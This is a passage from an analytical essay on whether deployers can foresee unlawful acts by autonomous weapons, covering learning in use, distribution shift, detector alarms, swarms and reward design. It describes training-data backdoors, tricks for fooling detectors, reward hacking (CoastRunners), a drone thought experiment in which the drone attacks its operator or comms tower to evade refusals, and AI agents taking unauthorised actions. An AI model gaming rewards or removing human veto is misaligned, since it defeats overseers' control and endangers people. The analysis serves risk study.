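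They argue for this but report no trial of whether officers can get to know a neural network in this way. Their argument also supports the premise less than the remark about unknown mistakes suggests. If some commanders can learn enough to deploy an opaque weapon responsibly, opacity doesn't make its unlawful acts unforeseeable for every deployer. A deployer can also guard against failure modes she doesn't know about by using the weapon in an area that civilians have left, as in Miller's trench example, because hardly any farmers remain there for an unexpected error to kill.

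### Weapons that learn in use

Hellström's *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* argues that the ability to learn is decisive for whether moral responsibility should be assigned to the robot itself. But learning would make a difference to foresight only if it continued after testing, since even a frozen model has already learned.

The munition is a poor candidate, because it destroys itself in its first attack. Replace it with a drone that drops bombs and comes home. In training, the procedure that adjusts each weight is roughly

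new weight = old weight − step size × slope,

where the slope is how fast the error grows as the weight increases. If the old weight is 0.80, the step size 0.01 and the slope 5, the new weight is 0.75. A drone that learned in use would carry out the same procedure on what its camera recorded. Any single change is tiny, but they add up. A type of lorry that scored 0.88 in the tests might score 0.91 after a month, and the drone would begin to attack it.

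The updates require correct answers, and nobody would be there to supply them, so the engineers would have to use a substitute, such as whether the target burned. Because tractors burn too, the drone would record its attack on the farmer as a success, and the update would raise the score it gives the next tractor.

Once the weights change, the failure rate that the testers measured and the list of failure modes may no longer be accurate. The new rate may be lower or much higher, and nobody can know until somebody tests the new weights.

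Updates can also erase old abilities. A network uses the same weights for all its tasks, so if the drone spends the month over desert, the updates will change weights that it needs over farmland, and no farmland pictures will come in to reveal the damage. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to single digits and then to add two. It quickly lost the first skill while learning the second. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, which is easier in a data centre than on a small drone.

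The enemy also has some control over what the drone learns from. He could tie orange cloth to decoys until the drone had learned that attacks on orange things fail, and then tie it to his tanks. This is called poisoning, and it can do more damage than ordinary camouflage because it changes the model itself. In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues showed that poisoning can be hard to notice. They added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to a training set and labelled them as speed limits. The network then read ordinary signs about as well as a clean one, but it misread more than 90 per cent of the stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. A test without stickers would not have revealed the problem. The network was trained in the ordinary way, before use, so a frozen model can be poisoned too. But people can inspect a frozen model's training set before fielding it, which they can't do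 with the data a drone will learn from in the field.

### Who controls what a weapon learns

The lawyer Matt Scherer argued in 2016, in the post on blame published by the Future of Life Institute, that nobody can foresee how a learning machine will act. He reasoned that its behaviour depends partly on what it experiences after it leaves the factory, which even the most careful designers can neither control nor predict.

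In his example, an autonomous weapon previously used in the Caucasus accompanies a squad in Sana'a with orders to destroy sniper nests. It fires a rocket into a house because houses with similar features often held snipers in the Caucasus, and the rocket kills ten civilians. Soldiers who knew the street would have realised that glare from a nearby glass building made the house a bad place for a sniper. The officers involved had all used this model of weapon before without trouble.

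Scherer points out that a soldier who can operate one howitzer of a given type can operate them all. With a learning weapon, the soldier would need both "type training" in how the model works and learns and "unit familiarity", or knowledge of what that particular machine had learned in its earlier battles. Unit familiarity would be hard to acquire, because the machine collects a great deal of data and it may not be obvious which parts will matter in the next city. Scherer doesn't claim that the problem is insoluble.

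The mistake in this story may not depend on learning after fielding. A frozen model would make it too if its designers had trained it on pictures from the Caucasus and the army then used it somewhere else. Scherer's argument also works better for designers than for deployers. The designers couldn't know where the weapon would fight when they sold it, but by the time the major sends it to Sana'a, the experiences that shaped it have already happened and the army presumably has a record of them. Engineers could copy its weights and test them on pictures of Sana'a before she decides. Scherer's argument is strongest for a weapon that keeps learning during the patrol, because engineers couldn't test in advance what it would become.

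Swoboda, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, replies to this kind of argument that the programmer still controls when and how a weapon learns. The programmer might, for instance, switch learning off in flight, let only a few of the weights change, or require someone to approve each update. This is compatible with Scherer's position, which concerns what the machine will learn from its experience rather than the conditions under which it learns. But control over timing restores much of the lost foresight, because the weapon can learn for a month, stop, go through the tests again and return to service with its new weights fixed. If a foreign army buys the weapon, the programmer may lose this control to the buyer. In either case, a deployer faces a weapon that has changed since it was last tested only if somebody decided to let it change.

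China has proposed making such changes one condition for a ban. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) reports that a Chinese position paper of April 2018 listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. Four were lethality, no human control during the whole task, no way to stop the device, and indiscriminate killing. The fifth was "evolution", meaning that the device learns by interacting with its environment and expands its functions "in a way exceeding human expectations". China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) used the same list to define unacceptable weapons, proposed prohibiting weapons that have all five characteristics, and asked for more specific criteria for evolution.

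Such criteria would be needed because the paper doesn't specify whose expectations count, or how far a weapon must exceed them. A drone that adjusts its scores within limits its designers set might not qualify, even if nobody had tested the new scores. And because the ban covers only weapons with all five marks, one that learned without any limits would escape it if it had a working off switch. Kania concludes that such a ban could be largely symbolic and implicitly legitimise most autonomous weapons. But Chinese delegates interviewed for a study quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons* did not consider the definition narrow, given how fast the technology was advancing. China's *Working paper* (2025) supports further talks on autonomous weapons and doesn't mention evolution, but it is a general paper, much of it about landmines, so the omission is weak evidence that China has dropped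 the idea.

Kania also doubts that the Chinese military would want such a weapon, because it prizes central control and hesitates to accept even the uncertainty of giving human subordinates more freedom. Other armies may have similar reasons, since a commander who doesn't know what his drones have recently learned faces military as well as legal problems.

### Retraining in Ukraine

Colijn and Podar warn that a model loses accuracy if nobody retrains it as the war changes, and that a weapon that adapts itself may change beyond what its operators can monitor. Ukraine, which has more experience with this problem than almost anyone, has mostly avoided choosing between an outdated model and an untested one by having engineers retrain the models centrally and send out new versions.

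CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes how Ukraine keeps its drones' recognition models up to date. Companies train small models on small datasets so that they run on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly when the battlefield changes. The software comes on compact modules that fit many kinds of drone. The models need a continuous supply of new data because the Russians keep changing how they hide. Most of these drones were not autonomous weapons at the time of the study, and humans still made the decisions to attack. The study is therefore evidence of how an army updates its recognition models during a war, and a fully autonomous weapon could use the same kind of model.

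The models are trained away from the front, on data collected there. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, reports that in March 2026 Ukraine opened a portal with more than two million hours of combat footage, to which it adds over five terabytes a day. *Development of interceptor drones* cites a defence ministry statement that more than 100 companies were training, fine-tuning and validating models in a secure environment, using images of aerial targets from different sensors, times of day and weather conditions. UA.News' *Ukraine is integrating AI platforms for identifying aerial targets during combat* later reported more than 130 companies and over 1,000 models. Under the same arrangement, up to 12 British firms may train models on the data, which stay inside the Ukrainian system, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real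 combat*.

None of these accounts describes a weapon that changes its own weights in use. An army could keep such a weapon secret, so this doesn't prove that none exists. But armies have good practical reasons to train models centrally. A developer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* says that the hard part is getting data that people have properly labelled and cleaned, and that this matters far more than the quality of the model. A drone in flight has no one to label its data. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that machine learning is easier to put on drones when the task is specific and predictable and needs little processing power or memory. Training a model needs much more of both than running a finished one. Many of these drones also make only one attack.

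It is less clear how often Ukrainian drones get new models. CSIS says retraining is quick and the need for data is continuous, but gives no interval. Wood and Rebera mention retraining "in the course of months or weeks" for machine learning in general, and worry that a new version may replace the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it. That worry does apply to central retraining. Each version is frozen and could be fully tested, but an army that needs a fix before the next night's drone attack will be tempted to test only whether the fix works. Such a test could confirm that the new version no longer mistakes tractors for tanks, but miss new errors introduced by the retraining.

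Central retraining simplifies what Scherer called unit familiarity. If a thousand drones carry version 14, they all have the same weights, and an error by one is a warning about the rest. The deployer needs to know which version she has and what the testers found, but she doesn't need a separate history for each machine. However, she has less time to get to know that version in the way Wood and Rebera recommend. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to operate a drone with autonomous features in thirty minutes to a day, and whatever feel for its mistakes they acquire after that may be out of date when the next version arrives.

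## When the battlefield differs from the training data

Ukraine's engineers have to keep retraining their models because a frozen model doesn't adapt as the front changes. Testers measure every failure rate on a particular collection of pictures, so a deployer can use it to predict the next attack only to the extent that the battlefield resembles those pictures. Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train and test a model and the data the model processes in use. It affects even a frozen model that was tested very carefully. But a deployer can foresee some shifts much better than others.

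### Looks, proportions and meanings

Let x be a picture of a vehicle, and let y be the correct answer to whether that vehicle is a target. The joint distribution of the two, written P(x, y), gives how often each kind of picture comes with each answer. A shift has happened whenever P(x, y) in use differs from P(x, y) in training. Splitting the joint distribution up shows what can differ:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y).

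Here P(x) is how often a kind of picture turns up, and P(y | x) is the chance that the vehicle in such a picture is a target. P(y) is the share of vehicles that are targets, and P(x | y) describes what targets and other vehicles look like.

When people imagine a battlefield that differs from the training data, they usually picture a change in how things look. When snow covers the farmland, white backgrounds become common, so the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but a tank in the snow is as much a target as it was in the mud. Engineers call this covariate shift. In label shift, tanks and cars look the same as before, but their proportions change, so the distribution of labels, P(y), changes.

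In concept shift, the correct answer for the same picture changes. Colijn and Podar mention changes in military uniforms and in legal definitions, either of which can make a reliable cue misleading. For the munition, suppose the enemy gives fifty old armoured carriers to a charity that clears mines. A picture that used to show a target may now show civilians at work.

Real changes often combine all of these. Winter whitens the fields, keeps some farmers at home and leads tank crews to repaint their vehicles.

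### A road with few tanks

Suppose tests show that the munition attacks 95 per cent of the armoured vehicles that pass under its camera and wrongly attacks 1 per cent of the civilian ones. On a test range with 100 vehicles of each kind, and enough munitions to carry out every attack, that makes 95 attacks on armoured vehicles and one on a civilian vehicle. One attack in 96, or about 1 per cent, is on a civilian vehicle.

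Now the army sends the same munitions to a road with 5 armoured vehicles and 995 civilian ones. They attack 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 armoured vehicles on average and 995 × 0.01 = 9.95 civilian ones. The civilian share of the attacks is

9.95 / (4.75 + 9.95) ≈ 0.68.

About 68 per cent of attacks now hit civilians, even though the model is unchanged and misclassifies individual vehicles as often as before. Because a munition can attack only once, its deployer faces a 68 per cent chance that the first vehicle to score above the threshold is civilian. The same effect occurs in screening for rare diseases, where even a good test can produce mostly false alarms.

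Anyone with the two rates and a traffic count could have foreseen this result. If p is the share of vehicles that are armoured, the civilian share of attacks is

0.01(1 − p) / (0.01(1 − p) + 0.95p),

which passes one half when p falls below about 1 per cent. The count doesn't have to be good. If there are really 10 armoured vehicles among the thousand, the civilian share is 51 per cent, and if there are 2 it is 84 per cent. In either case the deployer has learned that she shouldn't send the munition there.

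She does need test results given as rates per vehicle, counted separately for armoured and civilian vehicles, because those would carry over to the road. The earlier figure of 2 per cent counted wrong targets per attack, so it depends on the mix of vehicles on the test farmland. If her unit has only that figure, it will badly mislead her about the road.

An army that has no patrol to count traffic could get a rough estimate of p, the share of vehicles that are armoured, by running the model over reconnaissance footage of the road. If the model scores a share q of the vehicles above the threshold, then q = 0.95p + 0.01(1 − p), so p = (q − 0.01) / 0.94. On this road q would be about 0.0147, which gives p = 0.005, or 5 armoured vehicles in a thousand. Chance could shift the estimate by a few vehicles, but it would still be clear enough to serve as a warning.

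Weapons without a learned model have the same problem. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* discusses missiles that home in on the strongest radio source in front of them and generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. They will predictably hit the wrong target when fired among civilian transmitters, and the article blames the people who fired them there.

Commanders can also choose a place where a high proportion of the objects are hostile. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss why American planners expect to accept more recognition errors in a war over the western Pacific than in a city. Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, says people have argued to her that once merchant ships have had time to leave a marked section of sea, nearly everything still in it is hostile. This argument depends entirely on p, so it fails if the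 fishing boats haven't left.

### When snow changes the rates

Suppose snow raises the share of civilian vehicles the munition wrongly attacks from 1 per cent to some value f that nobody has measured. The road was already a terrible place to use the munition, so consider a track near the front where half the vehicles are armoured, as on the test range. If f is 3 per cent, about 3 per cent of the attacks there will hit civilians. If f is 40 per cent, about 30 per cent will. Even with an excellent traffic count for the track, the deployer can't estimate what share of attacks will hit civilians, because she doesn't know f.

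She doesn't even know whether snow would make the munition more or less likely to hit the wrong vehicle. Snow might hide cars and tanks alike, in which case the munition would usually circle for an hour and come down. It might also cover the details that distinguish a lorry from a troop carrier, so that the munition mistakes one for the other.

Estimating the traffic from the model's own output now gives a wrong answer with no sign of the error. Suppose f has risen to 3 per cent and the army runs the model over footage of the snowy road. The model will score about 34.6 vehicles in every thousand above the threshold, 4.75 of them armoured and 29.85 civilian. An analyst who still assumes f is 1 per cent will calculate that 26 vehicles in every thousand are armoured and that 28 per cent of attacks would hit civilians, when the true figures are 5 vehicles and 86 per cent.

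The measured rates still apply when the traffic changes, and the deployer only has to use them with new numbers, but she has no measured rates for snow. This strengthens the unpredictability premise, though only so far, because she can see the snow. The army approved the munition for dry weather, and she knows that nobody has given her a figure for anything else.

### How far the rates move

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested how much weather affects detectors that look for missing people in drone pictures, and whether a person could guess the effect by looking at the pictures. They used three detectors of different designs and two sets of pictures taken in clear daylight, which they altered to imitate smoke, dust, rain, muddy water, darkness and other conditions, each at three strengths. Using only the clear pictures, they chose the score at which each detector reports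 a person, and then kept it fixed, as an army would have to.

In one of the two sets of pictures, rain made the detectors miss at most 11 per cent of the people they had found in the clear versions. When the pictures were artificially darkened to about a twentieth of their original light, roughly the level of a dim dusk, all three detectors missed everyone in both sets. They also found only 2 of 759 people in 300 real night pictures, so the result didn't depend on the artificial darkening.

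The comparison of smoke with dust is more worrying for anyone who wants to predict failures. At the greatest strength, smoke and dust left almost the same contrast in the pictures, but one detector still found 39 per cent of the people through the smoke and only 6 per cent through the dust. A deployer who judged the conditions by how clearly she could see might easily misjudge which was worse for the detector. Retraining on milder darkness helped a little. The detectors then found 6 to 19 percentage points more of the people in the darkest artificial pictures, but did no better on real night pictures. The paper is a preprint by two authors at a high school, who have published their code and all their results so that others can check them.

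A munition with an infrared camera would work better in the dark. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) gives this as a reason drones often carry one, but finds substantial data shifts within and between existing collections of infrared drone images, which differ in location, altitude, sensor and weather. *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) notes that such shifts often severely degrade performance, and that most methods for detecting small infrared targets assume they won't occur.

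Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), from European research institutes and arms companies, tested how well detectors trained on public, civilian pictures could find military vehicles. Their *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* used 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway. The footage is not public, so no detector could have seen it in training. The study scored detectors by average precision, which rises as a detector finds more of the objects and falls as it reports things that aren't there. The best came close to 30 per cent, where 100 is perfect. Extra training on drone pictures of Chinese cities improved results on footage shot from the air and worsened them on footage shot from the ground.

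The study shows that these detectors were not ready for the job, and it concludes that armies still need training data from their own domain. It can't show how much of the poor performance came from the shift to military footage, because nobody trained a detector on that footage for comparison, and many of the objects were small or half hidden, which is hard for any detector. Comparing the snowy Norwegian videos with the French ones doesn't separate the causes either, because the Norwegian videos were all filmed from the ground and the French ones from the air.

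The best-known snow figures are older and come from Project Maven, the US military's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite pictures. York (2024) cites Bloomberg for them in *NYT*, an article for the Kyiv Independent. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, but Maven's rate fell to 30 per cent in snow. York doesn't give the number of pictures or the soldiers' score in snow, so some of the drop may come from pictures that people would also find difficult.

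By Manson's account, Maven had trouble in Ukraine because the software had not been adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. The Americans gathered more satellite pictures and had companies retrain the models overnight, using the long column of tanks on its way to Kyiv. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that by May they were frequently passing the locations of possible targets to the Ukrainians, with 267 on the busiest day. People still chose what to strike, so Maven's record shows that an army can recover from such a shift once it has noticed it, but nobody would have had that opportunity with a munition operating on its own over the first snowy field.

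None of these tests measured f. Vinaykumar and Kamasani report mainly how many people the detectors missed. Liezenga and colleagues put military and civilian vehicles into a single class, so mistaking a bus for a tank would not have lowered a detector's score. The Maven figures don't distinguish tanks the software missed from tanks it misclassified. So there is good evidence that unfamiliar conditions can ruin a detector's performance, but much less evidence about how often they would lead to an attack on a civilian vehicle.

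### An enemy who causes the shift

Unlike snow, an enemy studies the munition. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gives the standard example in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to spot people approaching a squad, and for six days a group of Marines walked around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, the engineers challenged them to reach the sensor without being detected.

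All eight Marines succeeded. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and carried it in front of him. The system had learned what a walking person looks like, and none of these looked like one. Scharre cautions that the result was no guide to what such systems could do by 2023, and eight people on one day are a small sample. Still, the Marines needed only a day and no technical knowledge. Attackers with technical knowledge can do more. In 2019 Simen Thys and colleagues computed a pattern that hid people from a common detector when they carried it on a printed board about 40 centimetres wide.

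These tricks make a model miss things, which sounds like a military problem and not a legal one. But misses also change who gets hit. Suppose the enemy learns to cover his tanks so that the munition attacks only 20 per cent of them, and its rate for civilian vehicles stays at 1 per cent. On the road, the expected attacks on armour fall from 4.75 to 1, and the civilian share rises from 68 per cent to

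9.95 / (1 + 9.95) ≈ 0.91.

The munition keeps searching until something scores above 0.9, so each tank it overlooks gives it more time to find a tractor.

Decoys work in the other direction. Attacking a plywood tank in an empty field wastes a munition and harms nobody, but if the decoy is in a farmyard, the attack may kill the farmer's family, even though the munition responded to something that looks like a tank just as expected from testing. Armies have used dummy tanks for generations, so the deployer could know this failure mode well and still have no idea how often it will occur, because that depends on how many decoys the enemy builds and where he puts them.

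On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre urges caution even about systems that do very well in tests, because "we don't know what the enemy is going to do." He also thinks that some battlefield uses of autonomous weapons might make sense. Both views seem right. Commanders have always had to act without knowing what the enemy will do, and a plywood tank can also deceive an officer who uses artillery. The difference is that a human observer who sees a cardboard box creeping towards him is likely to become suspicious, even if nobody has warned him about this trick.

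### Knowing that the weapon has left its envelope

A deployer who can't always know the failure rate may still be able to know when the tested rate no longer applies. She can easily check with a map, a clock and a forecast whether the munition will be over open farmland in daylight and dry weather. But conditions can change after launch. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* points out that a sandstorm or snowstorm can make a highly reliable system unreliable within an hour. Engineers could give the munition a light meter and have it disarm itself when the light falls too low.

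The harder problem is that people define the envelope using distinctions that make sense to them, while a model may be sensitive to different ones. An envelope might naturally include "some haze," which would cover both smoke and dust, but Vinaykumar and Kamasani's detector performed very differently in the two.

Engineers therefore try to build alarms that respond to the pictures themselves. The simplest, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2017, uses the model's own confidence score. Unfamiliar pictures tend to get less decisive scores, so the alarm goes off when no answer scores highly. This fails when the model is confidently wrong. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a case that Military Times dates to 2021. An experimental US Air Force program had learned to find a single missile from a slanting angle. When it received pictures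 of several missiles from a different sensor, looking almost straight down, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. An alarm set to go off below 90 per cent would not have gone off. These are round figures that Major General Daniel Simpson gave in a talk, not results from a test report.

Other alarms use the several hundred numbers the network computes just before the score. Engineers record the usual values of these numbers for the training pictures, and the alarm goes off if a new picture's numbers are too far from all of those values.

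Any such alarm can wrongly go off for a familiar picture or fail to go off for an unfamiliar one. In 2018 Shiyu Liang and colleagues set their alarms to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures. For one network that sorts small photographs into ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the simple method also accepted 34.7 per cent of pictures from an unrelated collection, while their improved method accepted 4.3 per cent. Telling similar collections apart is harder. In 2021 Stanislav Fort and colleagues tested how often a method could pick out the unfamiliar picture from a pair, one from each of two closely related collections. The best earlier method was right about 85 per cent of the time, and a large network with much broader training was right 96 per cent of the time.

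Those numbers are encouraging, but they come from small photographs of everyday things, and an alarm's error rates can change with the battlefield just as the model's can. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) offers more relevant data, with six sets of aerial pictures in different kinds of weather and six accompanying detectors, so that others can develop ways to catch a detector's errors while it is running. The weather is simulated, so it is unclear how well an alarm developed on these pictures would work in a real storm.

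An alarm's usefulness to the deployer depends on what has changed. Suppose the munition checks one picture a second, and its alarm for unfamiliar pictures wrongly goes off for 5 per cent of familiar ones. That is 180 false alarms in an ordinary hour, so the munition can't end the mission at every alarm, but it can count them. In 200 familiar pictures there should be about 10 alarms. If snow makes half the pictures look unfamiliar, there will be about 100, and a rule could end the mission at 40. Successive pictures overlap, so they carry less information than 200 separate ones, but a difference that large is still easy to detect. Engineers therefore have the best chance of catching a change that affects the whole scene.

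The alarm would not detect the change on the road, where every car and tank looks familiar and only the number of each is unusual. It would also miss the charity's carriers, which look just like the ones in the training pictures. To learn of these shifts, somebody has to count the traffic or read the news. An army that does both can know about them in advance without understanding the network.

Misses are also hard to notice afterwards. Vinaykumar and Kamasani observe that when a detector overlooks everyone in a picture, its operator sees the same result as for an empty hillside. If the munition comes down after an hour without attacking, the deployer can't tell whether there were no tanks in the square or the munition failed to detect them. She may trust the next one more than she should when she sends it.

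Handing doubtful cases to a person would help. To protect civilians, the Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times go further and have an operator make every final decision to strike. But that requires a radio link, which the enemy can jam, and a drone that waits for approval is no longer an autonomous weapon.

Nearly all of these precautions would miss the tractor with the long boom. It was on open farmland, in daylight and dry weather, so the munition stayed within its operating envelope. Counting alarms wouldn't have helped, since one odd vehicle hardly changes the total. The strike would have been prevented only if the alarm had flagged that tractor in the moments before the dive and the munition had called off the dive in response, even though the alarm goes off three times a minute for no reason on an ordinary day. How much the deployer could have known about such a tractor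 depends on whether the testers' sample of farmland had contained enough similar vehicles.

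## Unplanned behaviour from goals, swarms and interacting systems

More pictures of farm vehicles would help testers find errors in one model's score for one object, like the error with the tractor, but not errors that arise only when the parts of a weapon, or several weapons, interact. Behaviour is emergent when nobody designed it into the whole system and inspecting the parts did not reveal it. If autonomous weapons often behave this way, a deployer might be unable to foresee their unlawful acts even after testers had examined every component.

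### What nobody checked and what nobody can calculate

In the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, quotes a definition of emergent behaviour as behaviour that comes from interactions between a system's parts and is not easy to predict from the parts alone. He gives the example of an ant colony, where thousands of workers build a complex nest. He thinks complex military systems with AI are likely to show emergent behaviour in a real conflict, though he gives no measurements.

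Some behaviour surprises people only because nobody checked for it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) mentions eight F-22 fighters whose computers shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everyone knew where the date line was, and an engineer who asked how the software handled it might have found the fault at her desk.

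Other behaviour follows from known rules, but nobody knows how to work it out except by running them. The philosopher Mark Bedau called this "weak emergence" in 1997. The usual example is the Game of Life, played on a grid of square cells. A live cell survives a step if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. One starting pattern of five live cells keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down, which people learned by running it.

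Even behaviour like this can be foreseen. A pattern in the Game of Life develops the same way every time, so anyone who has run it once can predict the next run perfectly. Testers can likewise learn about a weapon's emergent behaviour if they can run the whole system in conditions close enough to those of the war. The unpredictability premise gets more support from behaviour that nobody can test in advance, for instance because half of the system belongs to the enemy.

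### Seeking a high score

A model that learns by trial and error needs a score to show which trials went well. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program trained this way to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing video game. Human players see the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean good racing.

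The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to return just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course. The program still scored about 20 per cent more, on average, than human players.

Nobody had planned this, but anyone who had compared the points per minute in the lagoon with those for racing could have predicted it without inspecting the network's weights. Anyone who watched the boat could also see it. Engineers who train a weapon in a simulator and then freeze the model can watch its behaviour too, but only in the situations the simulator contains. Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon that is rewarded for reducing the sound of gunfire and goes on to attack building sites and fireworks. A simulator without fireworks wouldn't reveal this, but someone who read the scoring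 rule carefully might still foresee it, because other things in a city are as loud as guns.

In 2023 news outlets around the world wrongly reported that a US Air Force drone had "killed its operator" in a simulation. The story came from a talk in London by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He described a drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites and attacked its operator for sometimes refusing permission. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, he said, the drone destroyed the communications tower instead. The Air Force denied running such a simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment from outside the military.

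Hamilton added that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Suppose the drone gets 10 points per site and the operator approves 6 attacks out of 10. The drone earns 60 points if it obeys him, but could earn 100 if nobody could refuse it. Deducting 20 points for each attack it makes after a refusal ensures that disobeying him lowers its score (10 − 20 = −10), but a drone that has destroyed the tower receives no refusals and can still earn 100. An engineer can find this flaw by asking which actions would raise the score. Training would produce the behaviour only if the simulator let the drone destroy the operator or the tower. The thought experiment is therefore an odd example of unpredictability, because the people who tell it have predicted what the drone would do.

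Real systems also exceed their permissions, and AI agents took unauthorised actions during tests in 2026.

### Simple rules in large groups

In 1995 the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues simulated 300 particles that moved at a constant speed across a square field whose opposite edges joined up. At each step, every particle took the average direction of all the particles within a distance of 1, including itself, with a small random error:

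new direction = average direction nearby + error.

In the runs with little randomness, the error was at most about 3 degrees either way. On a field 25 units wide, the particles formed separate groups that went in different directions. With the same rule and error on a field 5 units wide, all 300 ended up moving the same way.

Nothing in the rule refers to groups or a common direction. The difference came from crowding. A circle of radius 1 has an area of π, so it contained on average 300/25² × π ≈ 1.5 particles on the large field and 300/5² × π ≈ 38 on the small one. The crowd's direction was random, so repeated runs could show that the particles would line up but not in which direction. John Toner and Yuhai Tu published a mathematical theory of this kind of ordering later the same year. Behaviour that people discover by simulation may therefore be open to mathematical analysis.

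Drones can use similar rules to fly together. An army that has tested twenty of them can't assume that two hundred will behave the same way, or that the remaining ten will if the enemy shoots down half. But engineers can vary the number of drones in a simulator. In 2018 Gábor Vásárhelyi and colleagues, including Vicsek, used an automatic search in simulation to tune a flocking rule, then flew 30 drones outdoors with no central control. The drones stayed together and avoided collisions and obstacles. This is good evidence that engineers can tune how a swarm flies, but the drones weren't choosing targets.

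Suppose an army links twelve of the munitions. Because tanks usually travel together, each munition lowers its threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 for anything within 200 metres of another's attack. One of them attacks the tractor, which scored 0.93. A lorry waiting nearby to collect the harvest scores 0.84. A munition on its own would not attack it, but a second linked munition now does, which lowers the threshold around the lorry as well. Each munition works as its designers specified, and testing them one at a time would never reveal the problem, though testing several together over a busy farm probably would.

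In this example, a link between the munitions spreads the error. Imani and Lan argue in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* that the safe behaviour of a group of uncrewed aircraft depends on the integrity of the local information and coordination between them. An enemy who could send false reports over the link might not need to fool any munition's camera.

### Programs that react to other programs

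On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes and then recovered most of it. In a report that September, two US regulators traced the crash to a program selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

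All this passing on raised the trading volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster. A simplified calculation shows how that can get out of hand. Let B be the number of unrelated trades in a minute, and let each contract that the program sells change hands k times. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, it sells

0.09 × (B + kS)

in the next. With k = 1 its sales settle at about 0.10B a minute, and with k = 5 at about 0.16B. If k is 12 or more they never settle, and continue to grow until the contracts run out or something intervenes. On the actual day, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price then began to recover.

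The designers of the selling program knew about the 9 per cent, but k depended on other firms' programs. Scharre points out that competitors are unlikely to share these, so nobody could have run the whole system beforehand. He also notes that the regulators' explanation is disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said he was at least significantly responsible for an order imbalance that helped cause the crash. Independent researchers have pointed to several causes. The crash is therefore better evidence that fast programs can worsen a disturbance than evidence of what started this one.

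Militaries have the same difficulty with each other's weapons. A navy can test its autonomous boats against one another and against a guess at the enemy's software, but not against the software the enemy actually uses. If both sides' boats fire back automatically, a false alarm could turn into a battle before any officer has understood it. Scharre adds that regulators can halt trading on a stock market, but nobody can call a pause in a war. This case supports the premise better than any other in this section. Still, commanders can foresee the general danger, and they could build in a safeguard like the five-second stop, such as a limit on how many shots a boat may fire before a person has to approve more.

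### The Patriot shootdowns

According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), earlier autonomous systems behaved relatively predictably because they followed a known set of rules. The US Army's Patriot air defence system followed such rules and had no learned model, but it shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

On 22 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base and killed both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the system classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification criteria included the target's flight profile and whether it replied to an electronic "friend or foe" signal. They were very broad because they had to cover the many anti-radiation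 missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

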